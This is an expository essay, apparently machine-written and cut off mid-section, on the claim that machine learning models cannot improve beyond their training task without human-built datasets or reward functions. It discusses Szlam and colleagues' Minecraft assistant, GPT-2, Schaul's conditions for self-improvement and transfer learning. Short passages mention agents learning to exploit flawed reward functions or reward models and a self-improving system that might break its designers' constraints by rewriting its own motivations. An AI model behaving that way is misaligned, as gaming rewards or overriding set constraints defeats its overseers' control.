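# The criticism that machine learning models cannot improve beyond their training task without new labelled data or reward functions

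## What the criticism says and where it was stated

Machine learning programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. One criticism of the field is that a trained model can only become more accurate at the task it was built for, and cannot take on a different task until a person prepares new data or a new scoring rule. Researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory stated this criticism in two sentences in a July 2019 proposal for a computer-game assistant, and partly agreed with it. Others had made it earlier, and prominent researchers were still making it in 2026.

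### How a standard model is made

A machine learning task consists of a distribution of inputs (which inputs turn up, and how often), a set of allowed outputs, and a measure of how good an output is. In handwritten digit recognition, the inputs are small images, the allowed outputs are the ten digits, and the measure is the share of images the model gets right. The standard dataset for this task, MNIST, has 60,000 training images, each labelled with the correct digit. Labelled data like this pairs inputs with the outputs a model should give, and someone has to produce it.

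The model is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights (or parameters). At the start these are close to random, and so are the answers. During training the formula produces a guess for each image, and a second formula, the loss, compares the guess with the label and returns a number that is large when the guess is bad. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and the training program nudges each weight a little way downhill. This is gradient descent. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, $y$ for the label, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size, and one step is

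$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Repeating this step many times produces a network that classifies digits accurately. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) put the error rate of the best networks on MNIST at 0.2%, very close to human level.

Deployment is the period after training when people use the model. Its weights normally no longer change. A digit reader could process a million envelopes and still have the same weights. Given the letter Q, it will return one of the ten digits because it has no other outputs.

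Some tasks have no list of correct answers. Nobody can label every moment of a video game with the best move, but anybody can read the score. For such cases engineers write a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and train the system by trial and error. The aim is to find a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\big]$$

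Here $r_t$ is the score the reward function gives the action taken at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over many runs under the policy, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best-known example from the 2010s is the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the game score. It estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each available action, and training corrects those estimates as the network scores points. The reward function replaces the labels and is just as specific to the task.

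A third method, self-supervised training, takes its targets from the data. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe it with a "task generator" $\mathcal{G}$ that splits a raw sample $x$ into an input and a target, $(x_{\text{in}}, x_{\text{tar}}) = \mathcal{G}(x)$. For a language model, the sample is a stretch of text, the input is its beginning and the target is the next word. The loss and the gradient steps work as before. Such models can train on a large part of the internet because no one has to label the data. Dupoux and his co-authors add that choosing the data and designing the generator typically take considerable human expertise.

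### The passage of 2019

Arthur Szlam and thirteen co-authors described the criticism in the "Self improvement" section of their 2019 research proposal, *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* They reported it as an "oft repeated" objection to "standard statistical ML" and named nobody who had raised it. The objection is that models can "improve themselves" only by getting more accurate at the one task that people designed them and collected data for. They also cannot "reconfigure themselves" to do other tasks until a human has built a new dataset or reward function.

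They called the complaint "not very precise" but "true in spirit", especially for the most successful models. They did not say where the imprecision lies, though "task", "improve" and "reconfigure" are all undefined. Their examples of successful models were object recognition, translation and language modelling. The wording fits the first two easily, because people supply the names of the objects and the translated sentences. It fits language modelling less well, because language modelling needs no labels. The complaint applies to it only through the broader word "dataset", since someone still assembled the text and decided that the model would be trained to predict it.

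Szlam and colleagues also conceded that the features these models produce "can be useful in many tasks", although they considered the models themselves inflexible. Features are the intermediate quantities a network computes between its input and output. A network that names objects in photographs has to detect edges, textures and shapes first, and these are useful for other tasks too. An engineer can keep that part of the network, attach a new output stage and train the result on a second, often much smaller, dataset. This still requires an engineer and a second dataset, so the group could accept that features transfer and still maintain their criticism.

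### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the criticism needs four premises.

1. Once training ends, the weights of a standard model stay fixed, so the model learns nothing from use. (Call this the frozen-weights claim.)
2. Nothing gets better at a new task without some signal that tells better outputs from worse. (The signal claim.)
3. For a standard model, that signal must come from a dataset or reward function that a human has built. (The human-source claim.)
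4. A standard model does not choose for itself which new tasks to learn. (The self-direction claim.)

The criticism is that a standard model can become more accurate at the task its builders gave it, but cannot get better at a new one until a human picks that task and builds a dataset or reward function for it.

The 2019 passage explicitly states only the human-source claim. That claim depends on the signal claim for its force, because it would hardly matter who builds the datasets if a system could improve without any signal. The word "themselves" implies both the frozen-weights claim and the self-direction claim. A model that engineers retrain every night does change, but one would hesitate to say that it reconfigures itself.

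One premise can also be false while another is true. A system might keep changing its weights after release while people write every label it learns from, which would make the frozen-weights claim false and the human-source claim true. Or a program might generate its own practice problems and check its own answers, but only within a single domain that a person chose. Unlike the other three claims, the signal claim concerns learning in general, and no particular model design could easily make it false.

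### Why the complaint stood in a proposal for a game assistant

Most of the celebrated results of the 2010s came from training one powerful model on one hard task with a lot of data. Szlam and colleagues wanted what they called the transpose, an assistant that is merely competent, but at a very large number of easy tasks. People would specify these tasks in their own words, sometimes badly, and many of the tasks would have come up only a few times before, or never. Nobody can prepare a dataset for each one, so anyone building such an assistant faces the criticism from the start.

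Szlam and colleagues saw Minecraft, a building game with 91 million monthly players in October 2018, as a forgiving place to try teaching an assistant through conversation. Its world is a coarse grid of blocks, and ordinary scripts can handle moving and placing them, so the remaining problem is working out what the player wants. In one dialogue they invented, a player sends the assistant to a tower "with the gargoyles". The assistant does not know the word, but there is only one tower, so it goes there, asks what a gargoyle is, and learns that it is the monster on top. A model could also learn this from many objects labelled "gargoyle", or from rewards over many rounds of play, but the conversation would require far fewer examples. Szlam and colleagues admitted that dialogue at this level was "still science fiction".

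They also set a modest goal, which was for the assistant to improve within a framework they had designed "but not beyond that". They thought two earlier systems had improved in this way: NELL, which collects facts from web pages, and Voxelurn, whose users teach it new commands for building with blocks. *CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019), the companion paper on the software, notes that neither the game nor the team's code supplies an explicit objective or reward function. Players would set the tasks and judge the results, so the training signal would still come from people, but the team hoped to do without the engineer who prepares data for each new task.

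The first version still relied on prepared data. In its release announcement, Meta AI (2019), then Facebook AI, described a baseline assistant trained on records of people interacting with earlier versions and on more than 2,500 houses that crowdsourced participants had built in Minecraft. By January 2021 the work had become droidlet, a kit of interchangeable components, some learned and some scripted, for agents that could run on a physical robot as well as in the game. On the first page of *droidlet*, Pratik, Chintala and colleagues (2021) repeated the criticism, writing that agents that learn flexibly "without human engineers carefully teeing up their training data" existed only in science fiction. They thought simulation might not solve the problem, since an agent may learn only what humans encoded into the simulator. Judging by Meta AI's *Introducing droidlet, a one-stop shop for modularly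 building intelligent agents* (2021), the company was presenting the kit that July mainly as a quick way to assemble and test robots.

The closest thing to a test of the 2019 idea was *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (Sun, Carlson and colleagues, April 2022). Crowd-workers connected to the agent through a web browser and typed whatever commands they liked. After each command, the worker marked whether the agent had carried it out, whether it had understood the words, and whether it had picked out the right objects. Other workers then translated the command into the agent's internal command language by answering a few small questions at a time. Software added these labels to the training set, retrained the module responsible and, after the first few rounds, put it back into service, with no engineer involved. The team ran 22 rounds and collected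 18,163 distinct, usable commands. The vision module joined in the eleventh round. Both modules ended up performing better than their initial versions on test data pooled from all the rounds.

Sun and colleagues described this as an agent that "improves itself". In one sense it did, because its weights kept changing after release and nobody with any knowledge of its architecture picked the training examples. But people wrote the new labels, "in an assembly-line style". When the team trained only on the agent's failures, they ran into feedback effects, so they switched to using every command, including those the agent had already understood. They reported that the rate of improvement depended mainly on how much money was available to pay for interactions. The command language never grew. It cannot express a request like "let's play chess", and more labelling would not have changed that. The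 agent became more accurate at its existing task, as the criticism predicts.

Szlam and two of his collaborators, Kavya Srinet and Yuxuan Sun, later helped organise a public competition at the NeurIPS conference, which Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*. By then the original Minecraft code was no longer being updated. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists it as archived, with the last change in November 2020. A later paper from the competition, *IDAT* (2024), presents a tool for collecting instructions in a Minecraft-like world, along with about 9,000 utterances gathered with it. The paper still lists a scarcity of suitable datasets among the field's problems.

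### Older and newer versions of the complaint

The criticism was made well before 2019. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) objected that learning systems of the day typically handled "a single pre-defined task in a well-defined, unchanging environment". They wanted a machine that starts from a small "seed" of code and keeps learning after deployment, and they built a prototype that learned to take part in spoken dialogue with people by observing it. They deliberately barred the machine from rewriting how it manages its motivations, because it might then break the constraints its designers had set. In effect, they objected to weights being frozen after training but were content for humans to go on defining success.

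Two other early versions come from works that Szlam and colleagues named as inspirations. One of these, *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015), gives perhaps the plainest example: a speech recogniser told to translate speech will never be able to do so unless a human programmer adds the modules by hand. This was correct for the speech recognisers of 2015, but it no longer holds for trained models in general, since multimodal models now translate speech on request. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni proposed a simulated world in which a scripted teacher sets increasingly difficult tasks and gives rewards of 1 or −1. They hoped that the explicit rewards might eventually stop and that curiosity would keep the learner going. Of these early proposals, theirs goes furthest towards removing the human signal, though only after a long period of training scripted by humans.

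Lake and colleagues, who are cognitive scientists, made this criticism using the deep Q-network and the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by hopping across ice floes. Engineers trained the network afresh for each game, on that game's score. If the goal or the colours of the objects change, its performance collapses unless someone retrains it. A person who knows the game can immediately switch to getting the lowest possible score, touching every floe exactly once, or beating a friend by only a little. One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to the game with years of experience and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this supported their own point that people never start from scratch and machines ought to face the same kind of learning problem. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the complaint.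 If prior experience is what makes people flexible, then a network with a great deal of it might be flexible too, and the problem would be the Atari network's lack of experience rather than a limit of trained networks in general.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik made the most forceful recent statement of this criticism in March 2026. Yann LeCun is one of the best-known deep learning researchers, and much of the work took place at Meta. They argue that learning in current AI systems is "outsourced" to human experts. Their illustration shows an assembly line in which research engineers and data scientists collect, format and curate different kinds of data, then use each kind to train another part of the model with a loss or reward function engineered for the purpose. The resulting machine cannot learn from its own experience. Their main example is large language models, which developers first train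 to predict text and then train separately through reinforcement learning on human feedback, with the order and recipe fixed in advance by people. Dupoux and colleagues write that such models learn "essentially *nothing*" after deployment.

This version goes beyond the 2019 one in two ways. It argues that the problem matters in practice because the world keeps changing and producing cases that were not in the training data, so a bigger training set cannot solve it for good. It also describes in more detail what people do for the machine, such as choosing the data, deciding when to switch from one kind of training to another, and checking how well it is going, all of which animals do for themselves. The paper is an essay with no experiments of its own, and its case rests mostly on the comparison with animals and children. It acknowledges that users can adapt a deployed model by prompting it,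 and that a growing body of research lets models adjust while in use. It calls such adjustments "minor variations over an overall rigid system" and suggests that fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

The word "outsourced" also makes this a claim about who does the work. If programs replaced the engineers on the assembly line, the resulting model could be just as frozen as before, but the claim that its learning depends on humans would be hard to defend. In Dupoux and colleagues' own proposal, an inner controller would direct the machine's learning, but people would still build the training environments by hand, along with the fitness function used to judge which machines have done well.

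## What "task", "improve" and "reconfigure" can mean

Whether a model can get beyond its task depends on how broadly the task is defined, which the complaint that Szlam and colleagues recorded does not specify. Some definitions make the complaint necessarily true, while others make it false of a language model that already existed when they wrote.

### Where a task begins and ends

Write the three parts of a task as $T = (P, \mathcal{Y}, m)$: the input distribution, the allowed outputs, and the measure $m(x, y)$ of how good output $y$ is on input $x$. The score of a model $f$ at the task is its average over the inputs:

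$$S_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\,m(x, f(x))\,]$$

The definition of a task has to include more for a game, because each move affects what the player sees next. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) therefore defines a task by a loss function, a distribution over first observations, a rule for how the next observation depends on the current one and the action taken, and a length $H$. $H$ is 1 for digit recognition and the number of steps for a video game, where the loss is the reward with its sign reversed. This definition covers both tasks with labelled data and tasks with reward functions.

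Some researchers define a task without the measure $P$. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) defines a task as a set of labels plus a decision function, and makes the distribution of inputs part of a separate "domain". Under this definition, moving a digit reader from envelopes to bank cheques changes the domain but not the task, whereas including $P$ would make it a new task. Either definition is fine, but the criticism is about improvement, so it needs a measure.

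Tasks differ greatly in breadth. A model that labels photographs with one of 1,000 object names can output only those names. The only other tasks its task contains are coarser ones, such as telling animals from vehicles, which an engineer can get by merging names. The model cannot count the animals or describe them in French, whatever photograph it is given.

"Predict the next word" is much broader. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to do only this, on the text of about 8 million web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, explain why other tasks come along with it. Learning a single task amounts to estimating $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$. A general system has to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, and because people can describe tasks in words, the task, the input and the output can all sit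 in one string: an instruction to translate into French, then an English sentence, then the French one. A language model's loss on a string $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

and the loss for translation alone is the same sum over only the positions that hold French words. A model that gets the probabilities right at every position makes both sums as small as they can be. The best possible next-word predictor is therefore also the best possible predictor of translations, provided that translations turn up in the text.

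GPT-2's training text did contain some French passages with English translations, such as a news story that quoted a politician in French and then gave the English. These were rare because the developers had filtered out non-English pages, and a language detector found only 10 MB of French in 40 GB of text. With a few example pairs in its input and no change to its weights, GPT-2 still scored 11.5 for French-to-English translation on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The best system trained without translated pairs scored 33.5 at the time. GPT-2 did slightly worse than word-by-word substitution when translating from English into French.

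GPT-2 translated poorly, and later models are far better. But nobody had built a translation dataset for it, so its ability to translate is a counterexample to the criticism. The argument about the two sums is weaker support, since no real model reaches the minimum. Radford and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that models learn tasks much more slowly this way than with explicit supervision.

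Whether translation was a new task for GPT-2 depends on how broadly its training task is described. If the task was predicting text, translation was part of it. But so is almost anything a person can write down, so under that description the criticism could never be false of a language model, and it would not identify anything such a model is unable to do. It seems better to specify the test first (these inputs, these outputs, this measure) and then check whether anyone built a dataset or reward function for it. By that standard, translation was a new task for GPT-2, just as reading letters would be for a digit reader.

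Radford and colleagues sympathized with the worry behind the complaint. They described the systems of the day as "narrow experts". The two most ambitious attempts to train one language system on many tasks had used 10 and 17 dataset-objective pairs, and Radford and colleagues suspected that hundreds or thousands might be necessary. Because it would be very hard for people to build that many, they looked for text in which people were already doing the tasks.

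### Improving, extending and reconfiguring

A model improves at a task when its score $S_T(f)$ goes up. It extends to another task when it goes from useless to useful at that task. Both words describe results, whereas "reconfigure" describes what changes in the system. It can mean changing the model's weights through further training, or adding new outputs, such as 26 letters for a digit reader. It can also mean getting new behaviour from the same weights and outputs by changing the input.

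GPT-2 could be made to summarise in this last way. Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article and let the model continue. The resulting summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, but removing the hint lowered the average score by 6.4 points. A critic who has weights in mind will not call this reconfiguring, though a user who wanted a summary and got one probably will.

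The distinction matters more in 2026 because language models often run inside larger programs that can change even when the model does not. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write code, treats such a system as a pair $(W, C)$, where $W$ is the frozen weights and $C$ is everything around them: prompts, tools, document retrieval, checkers and the code that coordinates them. The agent can rewrite $C$ but not $W$. Progress is predictable and levels off if the range of things the whole system can do is fixed, but it can come in jumps if rewriting $C$ widens that range. The paper warns that frozen weights are not enough evidence that the range is fixed. So the frozen-weights claim can be true of a model while the system built on it keeps getting better at new things.

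### How the four claims depend on one another

The signal claim, that nothing gets better at a new task without something that tells better from worse, is close to a truth of logic. Take any task $T = (P, \mathcal{Y}, m)$ and reverse its measure to get $T' = (P, \mathcal{Y}, -m)$, like the *Frostbite* player who decides to aim for the lowest score. For every model,

$$S_{T'}(f) = -S_T(f)$$

so any change that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount. A system with no information about which of the two tasks it faces will make the same changes either way, and it cannot improve at both.

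This argument does not limit what form the signal takes, when it arrives or who sends it. The signal could be a sentence of instructions or examples in the model's training text. If "signal" means only labels or rewards prepared for the task in question, the claim is no longer trivial, but GPT-2's translations refute it.

The other three claims are empirical, and one has to check them system by system. None of them strictly entails another, though a few come close. If learning means changing weights, a model with frozen weights doesn't choose what to learn after release, because it no longer learns. But it might have chosen its own exercises during training. Likewise, even if people built every dataset, a system could choose among them.

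The signal claim and the human-source claim together imply the second half of the 2019 complaint. The self-direction claim adds that a human has to pick the task.

The frozen-weights claim is harder to reconcile with the complaint. In the first half of the complaint, critics accept that models can become more accurate at their own task, but a model whose weights never change does not do even that unless something around it changes. Critics therefore have to treat retraining as something the model does when they accept that it improves, but as something engineers do when they deny that it reconfigures itself. This is probably the largest imprecision in the original wording.

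The word "must" is also ambiguous. The human-source claim was about right as a description of how people made most models in 2019, but if it means that no other way is possible, one working counterexample would refute it.

### Schaul's conditions for self-improvement

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind works out what the signal claim requires of a system that gets no outside help. Schaul starts with a closed system, which has no inputs from outside and no outputs to it. The system contains an agent, which does have inputs and outputs. An observer outside the system judges the agent's performance, either by watching it or by testing a copy of it. If performance keeps rising, Schaul calls the system and observer together an improvement process.

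Because the system is closed, the agent never receives the observer's judgement. It has to learn from a proxy inside the system, such as a loss, a reward function, stored preference data or a critic (a component that rates outputs).

The agent has fixed, transient and learned elements. Learning does not change the fixed elements, such as code the agent cannot modify. Transient elements, such as the numbers a network computes while handling one input, disappear between episodes. Learned elements, including weights and stored knowledge, change in response to feedback, and differences in performance come from them. For Schaul, self-improvement also requires that the agent's own outputs influence what it learns from later. Without feedback to direct the changes, the process is only self-modification.

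Schaul then sets three conditions:

- **Feedback.** The proxy has to agree with the observer's judgement and go on agreeing as the agent changes. It also has to carry enough information, without too much noise or delay. An agent can correct its behaviour in the light of a reward, but it cannot correct the reward, so a badly designed one becomes easier to exploit over time.
- **Coverage.** A self-improving agent determines its own training data, so it has to keep exploring everything the observer cares about. Good feedback does not guarantee this. A judge that always prefers the better of two answers is no help if the agent never comes up with the better one.
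- **Scale.** The agent needs enough memory and computing power. Schaul mostly sets this aside as a practical matter, on the grounds that computing power keeps growing.

The abstract presents the conditions as sufficient for mastering any capability, while the body of the paper calls them necessary. As a position paper, it proves neither claim. Necessity is easier to accept. Sufficiency is partly true by definition, because feedback that wasn't enough would not count as "sufficiently informative".

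These conditions do not mention people. The proxy can be a program. In Schaul's example, a system searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a proof checker judges its output. The conditions therefore include the signal claim but not the human-source claim. Someone still has to choose the proxy, and Schaul acknowledges that a lot depends on getting the set-up right. People now contribute at the start, so it matters how many tasks one set-up can cover.

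In 2024, Schaul thought that none of the usual training signals would be adequate for a system that works entirely in language. Next-word loss is tied to real text, but it is a poor match for what people want from a model and cannot reach beyond the data. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but a system that keeps collecting them is not closed. A reward model trained on stored preferences can run without people, but the agent can learn to exploit it.

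Schaul suggests using many narrow "language games", each with rules that fit in code and a score at the end, because a reliable score is much easier to write for one narrow game than for everything at once. Eventually the agent might choose which games to play and write new ones, which would make the self-direction claim false as well. But this larger game of choosing and inventing games has no well-defined score, and Schaul does not settle whether a stand-in such as learning progress would be good enough.

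*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, calls the conditions the field's "implicit design checklist". According to the survey, the experimental literature shows what happens when one of them fails. Systems with bad feedback reinforce their own mistakes, and the outputs of systems with bad coverage lose variety. This is decent evidence that feedback and coverage matter in practice, but it does not show that a system meeting all three conditions could improve indefinitely. The survey also distinguishes "recursively" from "unboundedly" self-improving systems.

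### Three hard cases

A spam filter that retrains every night on its users' corrections keeps changing its weights, so the frozen-weights claim is false of it. The human-source claim is true, although users who move a message out of the junk folder don't mean to label data. It is less clear whether the filter ever learns a new task. Spammers constantly change what they send, so $P$ changes, and on the strict definition the filter faces a new task every day. Surely no one making the complaint means that. "New task" should instead mean new outputs or a new measure, and by that standard the filter improves, or at least keeps up, without extending to a new task.

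A chess program that learns by playing itself needs no human games. The proxy it learns from, who won each game, is exactly what an outside observer would measure, so Schaul's feedback problem mostly disappears. The human-source claim is literally true, because programmers wrote the rules and the reward for winning. But those rules are short and do not tie the program's skill to that of the people who wrote them, so being human-made is a much weaker limitation here than it is for a dataset of labelled photographs. The self-direction claim is fully true, since the program did not choose chess and will not move on to draughts.

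Finally, suppose someone invents a card game and types the rules into a chatbot, which then plays sensibly. The player has built neither a dataset nor a reward function, so the 2019 wording is wrong about this case, even though a person picked the game and explained it. Whether the chatbot has learned anything depends on what counts as part of the agent, and Schaul insists on clear boundaries for the agent for this sort of reason. At first the rules exist only in the conversation, which puts them among Schaul's transient elements, and a fresh copy of the model would have no information about the game. If the surrounding program saves the rules to a file and loads them the next day, the knowledge persists. It arguably counts as learned if the file is part of the agent, even though no weights have changed.

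### Whether people are any different

One objection is that people also depend on learning signals that they did not create. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats the basic rewards behind animal learning as products of evolution. Play and exploration, for example, probably became enjoyable because they helped animals reproduce.

Singh and colleagues illustrated the idea with a simulated creature on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature's fitness went up by one for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not itself add to fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions in worlds where the food and water were in different corners, and let the creature learn for 75,000 steps. Many of these functions led to higher fitness than the best reward based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised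 thirst. The inherited reward captured what the worlds had in common, and the creature learned for itself where the water was.

Dupoux and colleagues, who make the complaint forcefully against AI, accept much of this for animals. They point out that no animal starts as a blank slate, and suggest that evolution also fixed the rules for when to explore, plan or act. Even infants' preference for faces is just a preference for a dark T-shaped pattern on a light background. If we also count what parents and schools provide, something like the human-source claim seems to be true of humans.

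The natural reply is that people do not need a new drive for every new task. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions a man who set himself the goal of parking in every space at his local supermarket. In their own experiment, the researchers asked participants to invent a single-player game with a score in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. They collected 98 games and translated them by hand into small programs. Five common structures accounted for almost half of the programs' content, but half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. Each participant had in effect written a new reward function, although at the experimenters' request.

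Davidson and colleagues also built a program that invents games. Judges rated its games about as highly as people's when they were similar in kind to the human ones. They rated the other games lower on several measures, including how human-like they seemed. The program had learned from the human games, so it hardly shows a machine setting its own goals unaided, but it does suggest that a program can learn to make up goals from a small number of examples.

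Adopting an arbitrary goal can make learning harder for people too. In Molinaro and Collins's *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2026), volunteers learned which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some rounds, a correct press earned a point. In others, it produced an abstract image that the experimenters had just labelled as the goal. People could learn from these images, but less well than from points, even when the goal image stayed the same throughout the round. Their accuracy fell further as the number of goal images rose from one to four. In a second experiment, participants did better when a simple rule separated goals from non-goals, such as all the goal shapes being filled in. Molinaro and Collins think that holding a goal in mind takes up working memory until the person can reduce it to a rule like this.

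I find the reply convincing on the narrow point it makes.

The volunteers did get their goals from an experimenter, but they needed only a one-word label, where an image classifier would have needed a new labelled dataset. People differ from the models of 2019 in how many tasks one inherited set of rewards covers. This is a difference of degree, so human-made training signals do not by themselves put a machine in a different category from people. Such signals limit a machine severely if they cover only one task, but much less if they cover thousands.

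### Adaptability as speed and range

If the difference is one of degree, it should be measurable. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), again including LeCun, want AI researchers to aim for adaptability instead of "general" intelligence. They define adaptability as how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn. They propose speed as the metric but offer no comparable measure of range. They also restrict the tasks outside human abilities to those with "utility", but don't define that word.

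Goldfeder and colleagues do not use people as the standard, because they consider human intelligence specialised as well. Magnus Carlsen, in their example, is good at chess only by comparison with other humans. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

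They also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. A learner gets faster on some tasks by making assumptions that do not suit others. Any real system will therefore be unable to learn some new tasks in reasonable time, so the complaint is informative only if it specifies which tasks matter.

Dupoux and colleagues suggest more concrete tests, such as counting the attempts a system needs to learn a new video game, or the hours of exposure it needs to acquire a language, and comparing the result with people's. These tests can mislead, because a system trained on something similar will seem to learn quickly. The AI researcher François Chollet accounts for this by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skills relative to its prior knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues consider his definition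 the closest to their own.

A more important difficulty for the complaint is that people may do much of the work of adapting a model. A team of engineers with a well-organised process might retrain a model for a new task in an afternoon. This would count as fast adaptation if only time were measured, even though people had chosen the task, prepared the data and run the training. A fair test would have to record how much work people did for each new task as well as how long the learning took.

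## The models the criticism fits best: classifiers, translators and game players

An engineer can count exactly how many numbers an image classifier would need for a new task. The criticism also fits translators and game players from the same period, though for different reasons.

### Inside an image classifier

Consider a network that names the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 names. (ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, has this form.) Its earlier layers turn the photograph into a list of 2,048 features, $h$. For each name $k$, the last layer has 2,048 weights, $w_k$, and one extra number, $b_k$. It multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds everything up to get a score:

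$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

That makes 2,049 weights for each name and 2,049,000 for the whole layer. Another formula, the softmax, turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities sum to one whatever the photograph shows. Suppose it shows an okapi, a relative of the giraffe with striped legs, and "okapi" is not among the names. "Zebra" might score −5 and the other 999 names −15 each. All the scores are low, but the softmax depends only on the differences between them, so "zebra" gets a probability of $e^{10}/(e^{10}+999)$, or about 96%.

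Engineers can make the program decline to answer when the highest probability falls below some threshold, although that would not help here. They can also replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each name, which allows the network to reject all 1,000 names but still gives it no way to name the okapi.

For that, the network needs a 1,001st output with 2,049 new weights, and something has to set them. With the usual loss for classifiers, $-\log p$ of the correct name, the slope for each name's weights is

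$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - y_k)\,h$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct name and 0 if it is not. On a photograph labelled "okapi", $p_k - y_k$ is negative for the new output, so gradient descent adds a little of $h$ to its weights and similar photographs will score higher. On every other photograph it subtracts a little. If the engineers add the output but no okapi photographs, training only ever subtracts, and the network learns never to answer "okapi". This is the signal claim at the scale of a single output. The other three claims hold for this network as well, since its weights stay fixed in use and people chose the names and labelled the photographs.

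### Translators and game players

A translation model has far more possible outputs than a classifier, because it builds sentences from a vocabulary of perhaps 32,000 word fragments. But an English-to-French model is trained only on English sentences paired with French ones, and its input format gives users no way to request Spanish.

*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported that almost all neural translation systems at the time handled a single language pair. Google supported more than 100 languages, so covering every pair with separate models would in theory take about $100^2$ models. Even translating only to and from English would take more than 200. Each model also needs its own translated sentences, which are much harder to find when neither language is English.

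The deep Q-network, the Atari player, has a different limitation. It has one output for each joystick action, and since the console allows at most 18 actions, the same outputs would do for any game. What ties the network to its task is the meaning of the numbers. Each output estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and training pushes the estimates towards

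$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the situation that follows. Suppose the player now wants the lowest possible score, as in the *Frostbite* example. Picking the action with the lowest estimate is not a reliable way to get it, because the "max" means that every estimate assumes a return to chasing points on the next move. The new goal needs new estimates, which take a new reward function and more play.

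Szlam and colleagues list game-playing in their introduction among the "narrow, well-defined tasks" on which machine learning had advanced most, though they do not name game players when they state the criticism. The description also fits AlphaZero, which needed no human games but trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go.

In terms of the task definition $(P, \mathcal{Y}, m)$, the classifier is limited mainly by its set of outputs $\mathcal{Y}$, the Atari player by its measure $m$, and the translator by its inputs, which don't specify the target language. An engineer could fix the translator's limit quite easily, and one of the first exceptions to the criticism came from translation.

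### What transfers and what people still supply

Transfer learning uses what a model learned on one task to help with another. It shows that Szlam and colleagues conceded a lot when they accepted that features are useful across tasks.

Suppose a dermatologist wants a program that tells five skin conditions apart. An engineer can replace the last layer of the object classifier, ResNet-50, with a new one that has five outputs. The earlier layers turn any photograph into 2,048 features, so the new layer has only 10,245 weights. The engineer can train these on labelled photographs of skin and leave the roughly 23.5 million weights in the earlier layers unchanged. Because there are so few weights to train, a much smaller dataset can be enough.

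This works only if the features contain the information the new task needs. If photographs of two different conditions produce the same $h$, no new last layer can separate them. For example, a network that learned to recognise a dog anywhere in a picture may have discarded the dog's exact position, which a new task might need.

The engineer can then fine-tune the network, which means also continuing to train some or all of the earlier layers on the new photographs. Training uses the same gradient step as before, but starts from the trained weights instead of random ones. Engineers usually make the steps small, because large ones can wipe out useful features before the network has learned anything from a small dataset.

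People still decide that the five conditions are worth distinguishing, choose the outputs, collect and label the photographs, and judge when the result is good enough. Transfer learning mainly reduces the number of photographs they need. If a thousand examples can replace a million, it is reasonable to ask whether some models could do a new task with none.

### Three early exceptions

Johnson and colleagues had already built a translator capable of zero-shot translation, which is translation between a pair of languages with no training examples for that pair. They posted the work in November 2016 and published it in a journal in 2017. They trained one network on several language pairs at once and changed only the data, adding a marker at the start of each sentence to specify the target language. One model was trained on Portuguese sentences with English translations and English sentences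 with Spanish translations, but not on Portuguese sentences paired with Spanish ones. It could still translate Portuguese into Spanish when given the marker for Spanish.

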